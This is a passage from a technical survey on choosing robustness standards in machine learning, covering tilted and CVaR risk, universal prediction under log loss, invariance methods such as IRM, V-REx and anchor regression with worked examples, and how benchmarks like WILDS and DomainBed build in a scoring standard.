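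Their remedy recalculates the starting weights at every update and limits the effect of the tilt. It also clips extreme readings and makes smaller changes when the differences are within the noise. It measures each domain's loss against the lowest loss that domain has reached, much as regret subtracts a baseline. The resulting model ranked first on most of the six benchmarks.

### Choosing the parameter

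CVaR's λ is the easiest parameter to interpret because it can be set from how wrong the original weights might be. If five environments each have a weight of 0.2, and any one of them could plausibly make up a third of future cases, λ should be 0.4.

For tilting, a developer can choose t by deciding how much more an improvement in a bad environment should count than the same improvement in a good one. If two environments have equal original weights and their risks differ by Δ, the one with the higher risk gets exp(tΔ) times the weight of the other in training. Suppose improvements at a hospital with 50% errors should count three times as much as at one with 10%. Then t is (log 3)/0.4, or about 2.7. With a power mean, an environment with twice the risk gets 2^(q−1) times the weight. These rules set the training weights, but a developer can't tell from t or q how robust the finished model will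 be. Robey and colleagues make this objection to both parameters, and Robey repeats it in his thesis.

At high settings, training depends on very few environments. The *effective number* of environments, 1/Σuₑ², measures this. It is 5 for five equal weights, but at t = 5 it is 3.2 for predictor C and only 1.15 for A. When one environment dominates, gradient steps are noisier because each uses only a small part of the data. Tilted losses also curve more sharply as t grows. Li and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses, the maximum curvature eventually rises in proportion to t, so the safe step size shrinks like 1/t.

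Noise also biases the scores. If an environment's estimated risk has variance σ², exponentiating it has roughly the same effect on average as adding tσ²/2 to the true risk. At t = 20, a hospital with 50 records and a 20% error rate looks about three percentage points worse than it is, while a hospital with 5,000 records is hardly affected. Small environments therefore tend to get too much weight.

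Small batches cause the opposite problem, because they often contain none of the bad environments. With one record per batch, (1/t) log exp(tℓ) equals ℓ, so the tilt has no effect. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, propose a version for data streams that keeps the effect of t with the same computation per record as ERM. For larger batches, Horwitz and colleagues estimate the bias during training and subtract it. They also bound the amount of preference data needed. The bound scales with exp(4t) for tilting, which is about 3,000 at t = 2, and with 1/(1−λ)² for CVaR, which is 16 for the worst quarter.

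*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) shows that if every group's estimated risk is within ε of its true value, the tilted risk is too, for every t at once. Trying many values of t on the same data therefore does not loosen this bound. But the developer still needs a rule for choosing among them. Li and colleagues tried eight positive values from 0.1 to 200 and used validation data to choose. Choosing by the average validation score reintroduces the average-case standard, and choosing by the worst group's score reintroduces the worst-case standard.

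## Universal prediction under log loss: the same choice in information theory

Information theorists have long used "universal" for forecasts that must work for any of many possible data sources. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, describe a universal predictor as one that doesn't depend on the unknown model behind the data but performs essentially as well as if the model were known. The data form a sequence x, such as a series of coin tosses or a text. A *source* is a probability distribution over sequences and corresponds to an environment. The forecaster knows a class of sources but not which one produced the data, and must assign a probability p̂(x) to every possible sequence.

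Much of this theory comes from file compression. Any forecast p̂ gives a code that stores x in about −log₂ p̂(x) bits, so a sequence with forecast probability 1/8 takes three bits. This length is the forecast's log loss. Someone who knew that source θ produced the data would use its true probabilities p_θ(x), so not knowing the source adds log(p_θ(x)/p̂(x)) to the length. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

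### Averages, worst sources and worst sequences

The average extra length on data from source θ is the forecast's *redundancy* there:

D(p_θ‖p̂) = Σ p_θ(x) log(p_θ(x)/p̂(x)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the forecast to the source. It is also the forecast's regret, because under log loss no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. A forecaster can combine the redundancies in two ways, or look at single sequences instead:

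- *Average redundancy* under a prior w, which gives each source a weight: Σ w(θ) D(p_θ‖p̂).
- *Worst-source redundancy:* max_θ D(p_θ‖p̂).
- *Worst-sequence regret:* maxₓ log(max_θ p_θ(x)/p̂(x)).

Worst-sequence regret compares the forecast on each sequence with the source that fits that sequence best in hindsight, so it makes sense even if no random process produced the data.

For average redundancy, the best forecast is the *Bayesian mixture* p_w(x) = Σ w(θ)p_θ(x), because

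Σ w(θ)D(p_θ‖p̂) = Σ w(θ)D(p_θ‖p_w) + D(p_w‖p̂).

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when p̂ = p_w. The other term is the *mutual information* between source and sequence, which measures how much the sequence reveals about its source.

Merhav and Feder also report that for any forecast, some mixture has a redundancy at least as low on every source in the class. If only redundancy matters, it is therefore enough to consider mixtures, and choosing a standard amounts to choosing a prior.

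### The redundancy-capacity theorem

For the worst source, the right prior is the one that maximises mutual information:

min over p̂ of max_θ D(p_θ‖p̂) = max over w of I_w(θ; X).

This is the *redundancy-capacity theorem*. Merhav and Feder credit it first to Robert Gallager and then, independently, to Davisson and Leon-Garcia, to Ryabko and to others. The right-hand side is called the capacity because it is also the highest rate at which someone could send messages by choosing θ and letting the receiver see x. The best forecast is the mixture under the *capacity-achieving prior*.

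One half of the proof is that a forecast's worst-case redundancy is at least its average redundancy under any prior, which is at least the mutual information. *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2025) proves the other half by contradiction for a more general version. If the mixture's redundancy on some source exceeded the capacity, moving a little weight to that source would raise the mutual information, which is already at its maximum.

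For the two clinics, with disease rates of 0.2 and 0.7, the theorem gives the same forecast that minimised the larger regret, 0.445. The capacity-achieving prior puts weights of about 0.51 on clinic 1 and 0.49 on clinic 2, so the forecast is 0.51 × 0.2 + 0.49 × 0.7 = 0.445. The capacity equals the regret at each clinic, 0.133 nats.

The worst-case forecast of 0.5 came from weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which maximise the entropy of the mixture. Mutual information is that entropy minus the average entropy within the clinics. Maximising mutual information instead puts less weight on clinic 2, whose patients are harder to predict even when the clinic is known.

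### Longer sequences

Suppose the forecaster sees a series of patients from one clinic and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. With equal prior weights, the first forecast is 0.45. If the first three patients are sick, clinic 2 then has 98% of the weight and the next forecast is 0.69. The mixture raises the weight of sources that have predicted well, whereas group DRO raises the weight of environments with high loss.

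The equal mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that either clinic does, so its extra code length is at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, for the whole series. Over 100 patients, this is less than 0.007 nats per patient. With 300 known sources, the limit is log 300, or 5.7 nats in total.

One outlier among ten sites could also pull the minimax-regret prediction far from the other nine, but here an outlier adds little because a few observations are enough to identify it. Merhav and Feder give the extreme case of one source that produces only zeros and another that produces only ones. The divergence between the two sources is infinite, yet an equal mixture is within log 2 of both. These results don't help a predictor that must stay fixed or never learns the outcomes.

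Merhav and Feder argue that preparing for the worst source is less pessimistic here than it sounds. When sequences are long, any forecast has a redundancy near or above the capacity for almost all sources, as weighted by the capacity-achieving prior, so the worst source is nearly typical. But "almost all" depends on that prior, and a user who expects a particular few sources may still do much better with a different prior.

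### Normalised maximum likelihood

For the worst sequence, the best forecast is *normalised maximum likelihood* (NML), which Yuri Shtarkov published in 1987:

p̂(x) = max_θ p_θ(x)/K, where K = Σ max_θ p_θ(x).

The sum runs over all sequences. NML has the same regret, log K, on every sequence. Since probabilities add up to 1, any other forecast must give some sequence less probability than NML does, so its regret on that sequence is higher than log K.

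For one patient at an unknown clinic, the best-fitting source gives probability 0.7 if the outcome is disease and 0.8 if it is no disease. These sum to K = 1.5, so the NML forecast of disease is 0.7/1.5, or about 0.467. The earlier forecasts for the same two clinics were 0.45, 0.5 and 0.445.

Two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias show the differences better. If the bias is chosen to fit each sequence best, two heads and two tails each have probability 1, and head-tail and tail-head each have probability 1/4. These sum to K = 2.5, so NML gives 0.4 to each constant sequence and 0.1 to each mixed one, with a regret of log 2.5, or 0.916, on all four. The *Laplace mixture*, which treats all biases as equally likely, gives 1/3 to each constant sequence and 1/6 to each mixed one. Its regret is 1.099 on the constant sequences and 0.405 on the mixed ones.

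The capacity-achieving prior for two tosses puts weight 15/34 on a coin that always lands heads, 15/34 on one that always lands tails, and 2/17 on a fair coin. The average redundancy in the table uses a uniform prior over biases.

| Forecast | Each constant sequence | Each mixed sequence | Average redundancy | Worst-source redundancy | Worst-sequence regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace mixture | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.330 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
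| Capacity mixture | 0.471 | 0.029 | 0.678 | 0.754 | 2.140 |
| NML | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.378 | 0.916 | 0.916 |

Each forecast is best by its own standard. The capacity mixture has a regret of 2.140 nats on a mixed sequence, but even a fair coin produces a mixed sequence only half the time. The other half of the time, the capacity mixture's log loss is 0.633 nats lower than that of the fair coin's own probabilities, so its average redundancy for the fair coin is 0.754 nats.

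NML is hard to use in practice. K can be infinite, and it is a sum over a number of sequences that grows exponentially with their length. The forecaster also has to fix the length in advance, because the probabilities depend on it. NML gives heads on the first two tosses a probability of 0.4 if the length is two, but 0.397 if it is three.

### From the mixture to NML

Bondaschi and Gastpar (2022), in *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors*, propose a family of forecasts between the two:

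p̂_α(x) = (∫ w(θ)p_θ(x)^α dθ)^(1/α)/Z, for α ≥ 1,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At α = 1 this is the Bayesian mixture. As α grows, the best-fitting source dominates the integral, and the forecast approaches NML if the prior has some weight on every source.

With α = 2 and a uniform prior for the two tosses, the integral for two heads is that of θ⁴, which is 1/5, and its square root is 0.447. For a head and a tail, the integral of θ²(1−θ)² is 1/30, and its square root is 0.183. Rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives 0.355 for each constant sequence and 0.145 for each mixed one. These values lie between those of the Laplace mixture and NML.

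The corresponding standard is

R_α(p̂) = max_θ (1/(α−1)) log Σ p_θ(x)(p_θ(x)/p̂(x))^(α−1).

The quantity being maximised is a *Rényi divergence*, a generalisation of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is also exponential tilting with t = α−1, applied to the extra length of each sequence instead of the risk in each environment. As α goes from 1 to infinity, R_α goes from worst-source redundancy to worst-sequence regret. R_α takes the worst source at every α, so lowering α doesn't help a user who objects to judging a predictor by its worst source. Bondaschi and Gastpar give such users another version, which also depends on a chosen weighting of the sources. At α = 1, that version is the average redundancy under the weighting.

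The α-NML forecast minimises R_α only under the prior that maximises a generalised mutual information named after Robin Sibson. For two tosses and α = 2, this prior puts weight 3/7 on each constant coin and 1/7 on the fair one. The forecast then assigns probability 0.438 to each constant sequence and 0.063 to each mixed one. Its R₂ is 0.827, compared with 1.036 under the uniform prior. As α increases from 1 towards infinity, the probability of two heads falls from 0.471 to 0.4 under the best prior for each α, but rises from 0.333 to 0.4 under the uniform prior. How much a forecast favours constant sequences therefore depends on the prior as well as on α.

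Bondaschi and Gastpar also treat α-NML as an approximation to NML that takes less computation. For sequences of independent symbols from an alphabet of m, they use Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice. At α = 1, the forecast adds half an observation to the count of each symbol. As sequences grow, α-NML's worst-sequence regret exceeds NML's by an amount that approaches (m−1)(log 2)/(2α). For coin tosses, that limit is 0.347 nats at α = 1 and 0.173 at α = 2. At α = 2, the forecast probability that the next symbol is k is proportional to √((n_k + ¼)(n_k + ¾)), where n_k is the number of times k has occurred. After one head, this gives a 77% chance of another, compared with 75% at α = 1 and 80% under NML for a two-toss sequence.

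### How much the standard matters in the long run

For a smooth class of sources with k adjustable parameters, the worst-source and worst-sequence optima both grow like (k/2) log n, where n is the sequence length, and the difference between them stays bounded. Vituri and Feder (2026) report in *Misspecified Universal Learning* that for a Gaussian source with d unknown means, the difference tends to d/2 nats. With one unknown mean and 1,000 observations, that is 0.0005 nats per observation. Merhav and Feder warn that the two optima can differ much more for richer classes.

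Vituri and Feder study another way to interpolate between the two standards. They keep the class of sources that the forecaster competes with but let the data come from a wider class. This gives worst-source redundancy when the two classes are equal and worst-sequence regret when the wider class contains every distribution. For any class in between, the best achievable value lies between the values for those two cases.

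Widening the class often adds little regret. In the Gaussian example, the extra regret vanishes as n grows, even if the data can be independent draws from any single distribution. The general upper bound behind this result is the capacity of a slightly enlarged version of the original class. This bound isn't always useful, because even a slight enlargement can greatly increase the capacity. In one infinite-dimensional example, the capacity grows like log n for the original class but like log² n for the enlarged one.

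In Bondaschi and Gastpar's 2025 paper, the forecaster trains on n sequences from an unknown source and then has to predict a new one of the same length. For long sequences of coin tosses, they prove that the lowest achievable worst-source redundancy is at least about ½ log(1 + 1/n), which is 0.048 nats for the entire new sequence when n = 10. Simple counting rules match this bound as long as the coin's bias isn't too close to 0 or 1.

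Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026), in *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, extend α-NML to this setting by replacing the prior with the weights that the training data imply. Their definition allows the training sequences to come from different sources, but their theorems assume that they all come from the same source as the test sequence. The theorems therefore don't apply to a developer who has data from ten hospitals and wants to predict at an eleventh.

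### A mixture over all programs

The broadest use of "universal" is *Solomonoff induction*, a mixture over every computer program that gives shorter programs more weight. A mixture with weight w on a source gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the source gives it. If a program of k bits has weight 2^(−k), the mixture therefore needs at most k more bits than that program to encode the data, however long the data. This guarantee varies by program and is weak for long ones.

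Neither worst-case standard would be useful for this class. For every sequence of n zeros and ones, some program predicts it perfectly, so NML and the capacity mixture both give all 2ⁿ sequences the same probability and forecast 50% at every step, regardless of the earlier bits. To learn from data here, a forecaster must favour some programs over others in advance.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that past experience can't justify this preference, because learning from experience already requires one. Program length doesn't determine the preference either, since it depends on the programming language. They propose favouring programs that are short given all the information already available. Another predictor can then do better only to the extent that its code already contains further information about the data.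 No computer can carry out the full calculation, so they offer it as an ideal, not a practical method.

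## How the standard changes which features a predictor uses

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because most of its cow photographs show green pasture. It fails on a cow on a beach. The background is useful wherever cows usually stand on grass, so whether a classifier should use it depends on which environments the standard includes and how much weight it gives the unusual ones.

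### A cause and an effect

Eastwood and colleagues tested their quantile method on a linear model that is simple enough to solve by hand:

X₁ = N₁, Y = X₁ + N_Y, X₂ = Y + N₂.

The noise terms are independent and have mean zero. N₁ has variance 1, N_Y has variance 2, and N₂ has a variance v that differs between environments. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. For example, Y could be the severity of an illness, X₁ a past exposure, and X₂ a blood test that some hospitals measure more precisely than others.

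A linear predictor aX₁ + bX₂ has the error (1−a−b)X₁ + (1−b)N_Y − bN₂, so its squared-error risk is

(1−a−b)² + 2(1−b)² + b²v.

The best a is 1−b for any v, which gives a risk of 2(1−b)² + b²v. The standards therefore differ only in how they set b, the weight on the effect. In a single environment, the best b is 2/(2+v), so a precise blood test should get more weight than a noisy one.

For a fixed b, the risk is a straight line in v that never slopes downwards. The average risk is therefore the risk at the average v, the quantile risk is the risk at the same quantile of v, and likewise for CVaR and the maximum. Each of these standards gives b = 2/(2+s), where s is the corresponding summary of v. Regret needs a separate calculation. It equals (2+v)(b − 2/(2+v))², and making it equal at the two extremes of v gives

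b = 2/√((2 + min v)(2 + max v)).

The table shows the results for five equally likely environments with v = 0, 0, 1, 1 and 6.

| Standard | s | Weight b on the effect | Risk at v = 0 | Risk at v = 1 | Risk at v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 2.889 |
| Average | 1.6 | 0.556 | 0.395 | 0.704 | 2.247 |
| Minimax regret | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 2.000 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 3.5 | 0.364 | 0.810 | 0.942 | 1.603 |
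| Worst case | 6 | 0.250 | 1.125 | 1.188 | 1.500 |
| Causal predictor | – | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

The *causal predictor* uses only the causes of Y, so its risk is 2 in every environment. The worst-case predictor still uses the effect, and it has a lower risk than the causal predictor in all five environments. A predictor with weight b has a lower risk than the causal predictor when v is below 4/b − 2. This limit is 5.2 for the average-case predictor. For the worst-case predictor it is 14, which is more than twice the largest v in the list.

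### What it takes to give up the effect

If environments differ only in the noise level v, and v can't exceed some limit M, the weight with the best worst-case performance is 2/(2+M), which is positive. It drops to zero only if v has no upper limit.

Breaking the link between Y and X₂ has the same effect even in a bounded set. Suppose that in one environment the blood test fails and returns random numbers unrelated to the patient. The lowest possible risk there is 2, and only the causal predictor achieves it. Since the causal predictor's risk is also 2 in every other environment, it has the lowest worst-case risk over any set that includes this one.

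The same reasoning links causation to the worst-case standard more generally. An *intervention* replaces the process that generates some variable, for instance by fixing X₂ at a million. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) note in *Anchor regression* that in a linear causal model, the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error over all interventions on variables other than Y. Arjovsky and colleagues use a similar set, which includes every intervention that keeps the average of Y given its causes the same and the noise in Y within a finite range. This includes extreme interventions, such as switching off the Sun.

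This set is much larger than a list of known hospitals and their mixtures. A developer who wants the causal predictor has to find it using data from a few training environments, where the effect may still help prediction. Invariance methods try to find it by looking for relationships that stay the same across these environments.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final step w, which turns the features into a prediction. It solves

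min over Φ and w of Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w having the lowest Rₑ(w∘Φ) of any final step in every training environment e.

In the linear example, if Φ keeps only X₁, the best weight on it is 1 in every environment, so the constraint holds. If Φ keeps both variables, the best weight on X₂ is 2/(2+v), which differs between environments, so no single w is best in all of them. A representation that discards everything also satisfies the constraint, but its average risk is 3, which is higher than with X₁ alone, so IRM selects X₁.

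This problem is hard to solve because every constraint contains its own optimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with a simpler version, IRMv1, which fixes w at the number 1 and penalises the squared derivative of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w. The penalty is zero when rescaling the predictor's outputs wouldn't lower the risk in any environment. The derivative for aX₁ + bX₂ contains the term 2b²v, so two environments with different v are enough to ensure that the penalty is zero only if b = 0. The remaining solutions are a = 0 and a = 1, and a = 1 has the lower average risk.

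Larger problems need more environments. The main theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues covers linear predictors with d inputs and a representation of rank r, which keeps r independent combinations of the inputs, and requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments. With 100 inputs, that is more than 100 environments for r = 10 and more than 52 for r = 50. They found that two environments were often enough in practice, but had no corresponding theorem for nonlinear representations.

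Worst-case training over the known environments often amounts to minimising some weighted average of their risks, so it can't be relied on to find the causal predictor when minimising any such average gives a predictor that uses the effect. Arjovsky and colleagues show that subtracting a constant from each environment's risk, as regret does, doesn't change this.

### Extrapolating beyond the known environments

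*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) enlarges the uncertainty set directly. In the paper's minimax version, group DRO's adversary can also use negative weights, down to some limit λ_min, as long as the weights still add up to 1. With m environments, the score becomes

(1 − mλ_min) maxₑ Rₑ + λ_min Σ Rₑ.

Setting λ_min to −1 in the linear example gives the noisiest environment a weight of 5 and each of the others −1. The score is then the risk at v = 5×6 − 0 − 0 − 1 − 1 = 28, which corresponds to a hypothetical laboratory almost five times as noisy as any in the data. The best b is 0.067, and it approaches zero as λ_min falls further.

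The paper found a second version, *V-REx*, simpler and more stable. It minimises

Σ Rₑ + β Var(Rₑ),

where the variance is taken over the training environments. In the linear example, that variance is b⁴ times the variance of v, so it disappears only at b = 0. A penalty of β = 50 gives b = 0.23, and β = 500 gives b = 0.12. With β = 500, the risks lie between 1.56 and 1.64, higher than the worst-case predictor's risk in every one of the five environments. The penalty pays off only at new hospitals where v is above about 9.

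Equal risk is a poor criterion for choosing features when outcomes are inherently harder to predict in some environments. Suppose v is 1 everywhere but the variance of N_Y is 1 in one environment and 3 in another. The causal predictor's risks are 1 and 3, while predicting Y by X₂ alone has a risk of 1 in both. With a strong penalty, V-REx therefore uses the effect, X₂, and drops the cause. IRM excludes X₂ because the best weight on it differs between the environments. In the paper's own simulations, V-REx likewise performed badly and IRM performed well when the noise in Y varied.

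*Anchor regression* lets the developer choose how far to extrapolate. It uses an "anchor" variable that comes from outside the system, such as the environment label. For environment labels, Rothenhäusler and colleagues' objective is

(variance of the errors within environments) + γ × (variance of the environments' mean errors).

At γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the solution approaches the instrumental variables solution, a standard method in economics for estimating causal effects. For values of γ in between, the solution minimises the worst-case risk over shifts of limited size.

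In the linear example, all the means are zero, so γ makes no difference. Suppose instead that v is always 1 but laboratory calibration adds 1 to X₂ at half the hospitals and subtracts 1 at the other half. The best weight is again 2/(2+s), now with s = 1 + γ. It is 0.5 for least squares (γ = 1) and 0.17 for γ = 9, which protects against calibration errors up to three times as large as those in the data. The worst-case guarantee for shifts holds even when the causal coefficients aren't identifiable, such as when the anchor also affects Y directly and the method no longer recovers them.

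### When quantile risk recovers the causes

EQRM, the algorithm for minimising quantile risk, also pushes towards equal risks as α approaches 1. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this recovers the true causal coefficients under five conditions:

1. Y is a linear function of the observed inputs plus noise.
2. The allowed predictors are linear.
3. The loss is squared error.
4. The causal predictor has the same risk in every environment.
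5. No other linear predictor has equal risks at or below that level.

The fourth condition excludes the case where V-REx selected the effect. The fifth requires the environments to be different enough. In the linear example, two values of v are enough, because the risks are equal only if b = 0, and then only a = 1 gives a risk as low as 2. More generally, one environment that shifts a variable by a fixed amount, or sets it to a non-zero constant, is enough for that variable. The corresponding theorem for risk extrapolation requires three interventions on every input. Eastwood and colleagues' theorem requires interventions only on the effects of Y, provided the other inputs aren't too strongly correlated.

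Convergence can be very slow as α approaches 1. If EQRM estimates the distribution of risks with a single normal curve, its objective is the mean risk plus Φ⁻¹(α) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the standard normal quantile function. In the linear example, this again gives b = 2/(2+s), where s is the mean of v plus Φ⁻¹(α) times its standard deviation. For the five environments, b is 0.29 at α = 0.9, 0.21 at α = 0.99 and still 0.13 at α = 0.999999. A developer who sets α to a realistic share of hospitals to protect will therefore get a predictor that uses the effect.

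### Colored MNIST

The standard test of these methods is *Colored MNIST*, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They changed a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

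Eastwood and colleagues compared several methods on it, starting from either random parameters or a network they had briefly trained with ERM. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Random start | ERM start |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Group DRO | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| IRM | 52.5 | 69.7 |
| V-REx | 55.2 | 71.6 |
| EQRM | 53.4 | 71.4 |

ERM trained on greyscale images, where it can't use colour, reached 72.1% accuracy. When training started from an ERM model, V-REx and EQRM came within a percentage point of that figure, while group DRO barely improved on ordinary training.

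Group DRO keeps the colour because it helps in both training environments. Colour alone gives error rates of 20% and 10%, while shape alone gives 25% in both, so colour has the lower worst-case error. Colour also lowers the worst-case log loss of probability forecasts. For a network that could read shape and colour perfectly, the forecast with the lowest worst-case loss would be the true probability of the label in the environment where colour is 80% reliable. Its loss is 0.415 in that environment and 0.308 in the other, compared with 0.562 for shape alone. But it favours the label indicated by colour whenever colour and shape disagree, so in the test environment it is right only 10% of the time and its loss is 1.169.

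In every mixture of the training environments, colour is between 80% and 90% reliable, so group DRO does not protect against the test environment, where colour is 10% reliable. If negative weights are allowed, eight times the first training distribution minus seven times the second gives exactly the test distribution, since 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1. Weights of 4 and −3 produce an environment where colour is 50% reliable and therefore carries no information. If the adversary can choose that environment, the best worst-case forecast uses shape alone. The broken blood test had the same effect on the causal predictor.

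The training is fragile, since IRM, V-REx and EQRM did only slightly better than guessing when trained from a random start. The penalty's strength is also hard to choose. A developer with data only from the training environments will see that using colour improves accuracy there, and so will tend to choose a weak penalty. When the risk extrapolation paper selected models using only such data, in the evaluation suite DomainBed, average accuracy on Colored MNIST was 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx. The three methods also had similar accuracy on three datasets of ordinary images.

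### Objections to invariance methods

A feature can have the same relationship with the label in every training environment by coincidence. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how easily this happens in a model where some features have a fixed relationship with the label and d_e others have a relationship that varies between environments. With unlimited data from each of E training environments, linear invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the right predictor if E > d_e but relies on the varying features if E ≤ d_e.

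A weighted sum of the varying features looks invariant if it predicts the label equally well, and in the same way, in all E environments. This condition imposes E linear equations on d_e weights, with one weight for each varying feature. The equations normally have a solution when d_e is at least E. Ten hospitals would therefore be too few to rule out such a sum if their scanners and procedures affected 50 features. A predictor that uses only the varying features can even have a lower training risk than the correct predictor.

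Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a nonlinear predictor can almost match the ideal one on the training distribution and almost minimise the IRM objective, yet behave like ERM on nearly all cases from an environment far from the training ones. If the link between the varying features and the label reverses in that environment, the predictor's accuracy there is close to zero. They extend these results to V-REx and similar objectives. The nonlinear theorem shows that the objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would find it.

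Another objection is that IRMv1 tests a weaker condition than IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) distinguishes the full condition, in which the final step w can be any function, from the weaker one, in which w is a single number. In an invented example, a predictor outputs 1 or −1 equally often. The average outcomes for these outputs are 1 and −1 in one environment but 1.2 and −0.8 in another. Rescaling the outputs doesn't reduce the squared error in either environment, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero, even though the same output corresponds to different average outcomes in the two environments. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that a linear w could allow some non-invariant predictors, but expected the average-risk term to rule them out in general.

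Methods of this kind have also been disappointing in practice. In *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) cite several studies in which such methods didn't significantly improve on ERM. The paper proposes learning how images change between environments, such as in the colour of a tissue stain, and requiring the prediction to stay the same under those changes. This assumes that the changes don't alter the link between an image's content and its label.

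Even a developer who knows the causes may not want to use them alone. Nastl and Hardt reported in 2024 that, on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, models using all available features were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both in the training domain and in new ones. The linear example shows how this can happen, since its average-case predictor beats the causal one until the effect becomes more than three times as noisy as it was on average in training. Colored MNIST reverses the correlation between color and label, but many real correlations may never change that much.

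### Recent work

*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) extends IRM and describes an earlier extension, ZIN, which uses auxiliary information to divide the data into environments. ZIN helps when the records have no environment labels, but the environments must still differ in the right ways.

Other methods do not assume invariance. Freni and colleagues assume neither a causal structure nor a set of features whose relationship with the outcome stays fixed, but the guarantees for their worst-case random forests cover little beyond mixtures of the training environments.

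Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a different explanation of why predictors often work in new environments, and it needs only one training distribution. They consider yes-or-no predictors that use at most k of n features, and assume that the true rule is one of them. With about (d + k log n)/ε training records, where d measures how flexible the rules are for a given choice of features, every such predictor that fits the training data perfectly has an error of at most ε in the new environment. This holds if the features used by the predictor and by the true rule have the same joint distribution in both environments, even if all the other features change arbitrarily. Searching among 10,000 features instead of 100 only doubles the k log n term.

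This explains why a classifier that ignores the background can recognise a cow on a beach, but not how to obtain one when the background predicts well in training. Colored MNIST doesn't meet the condition, because colour and shape indicate the same label in 65% to 70% of training images but only 30% of test images. Preferring few features wouldn't help there either, because colour is a single simple feature that predicts the training labels better than shape.

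## How benchmarks build in a standard, and how many environments a claim needs

A benchmark ranks methods by a score, and a designer who combines results from many environments into one score has to choose a standard. Other researchers then tune their methods to raise that score, so they adopt the designer's standard, perhaps without ever thinking about it.

### Ten datasets and their official scores

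WILDS has ten datasets, including the wildlife cameras and the molecules from the section on quantile risk. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in the relevant fields to choose an official score for each dataset. Higher scores are better, and the table gives test results in per cent, except for PovertyMap, which uses a correlation.

| Dataset | Environments | Official score | ERM | Group DRO |
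|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | cameras | F1 score, averaged over species | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | hospitals | average accuracy | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | laboratory batches | average accuracy | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | molecular scaffolds | average precision, averaged over 128 activities | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | imaging sessions | accuracy, averaged over sessions | 51.2 | 47.9 |
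| CivilComments | demographic groups | worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | world regions and years | worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | countries, urban or rural | lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | reviewers | 10th percentile of reviewers' accuracies | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | code repositories | accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 | 65.9 |

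Koh and colleagues usually use the average when the test environments are new, and the worst case when the groups are known and only their proportions may change. For the Amazon dataset, they chose a quantile because they wanted consistent performance across reviewers.

Six of the scores are averages, but only GlobalWheat's gives every environment equal weight. The iWildCam score gives every species equal weight, because rare and endangered animals are the most important to monitor. A model's score could therefore drop only slightly if it failed at several cameras that photograph common animals. Camelyon17's test images all come from one hospital, so the average and the worst case are the same number.

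A model can look good or bad depending on how it is scored. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, ERM classified 92.2% of all comments correctly but only 56.0% in the worst group. On Amazon, its average accuracy was 71.9% and its 10th-percentile accuracy was 53.8%.

Worst-case training can do worse than average-case training even when a benchmark scores the worst group. Group DRO beat ERM on CivilComments but lost to it on FMoW and PovertyMap. All the CivilComments groups appear in the training data, and the worst one is a minority that group DRO can give more weight. The other two datasets also test on later years or new countries, which reweighting the training data doesn't address.

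Koh and colleagues also excluded datasets from WILDS if the change of environment did little harm to ERM. The results therefore show how methods compare where ERM does badly, but not how often it does so.

### Did the average hide the better methods?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that scores methods by average accuracy. For each of seven image datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time, trained on the others and tested on the held-out one. They then averaged the results over environments and datasets. They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods and found that none beat ERM's average by more than one point. With their usual way of tuning, ERM scored 67.0% and the best method, CORAL, scored 67.2%.

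*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) still says that no method has shown a significant improvement over ERM, but it cites DomainBed for this, so it isn't new evidence. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, earlier papers had looked more promising partly because many of them tested on a single split of the environments with an unusually hard shift, which is close to a worst case over splits.

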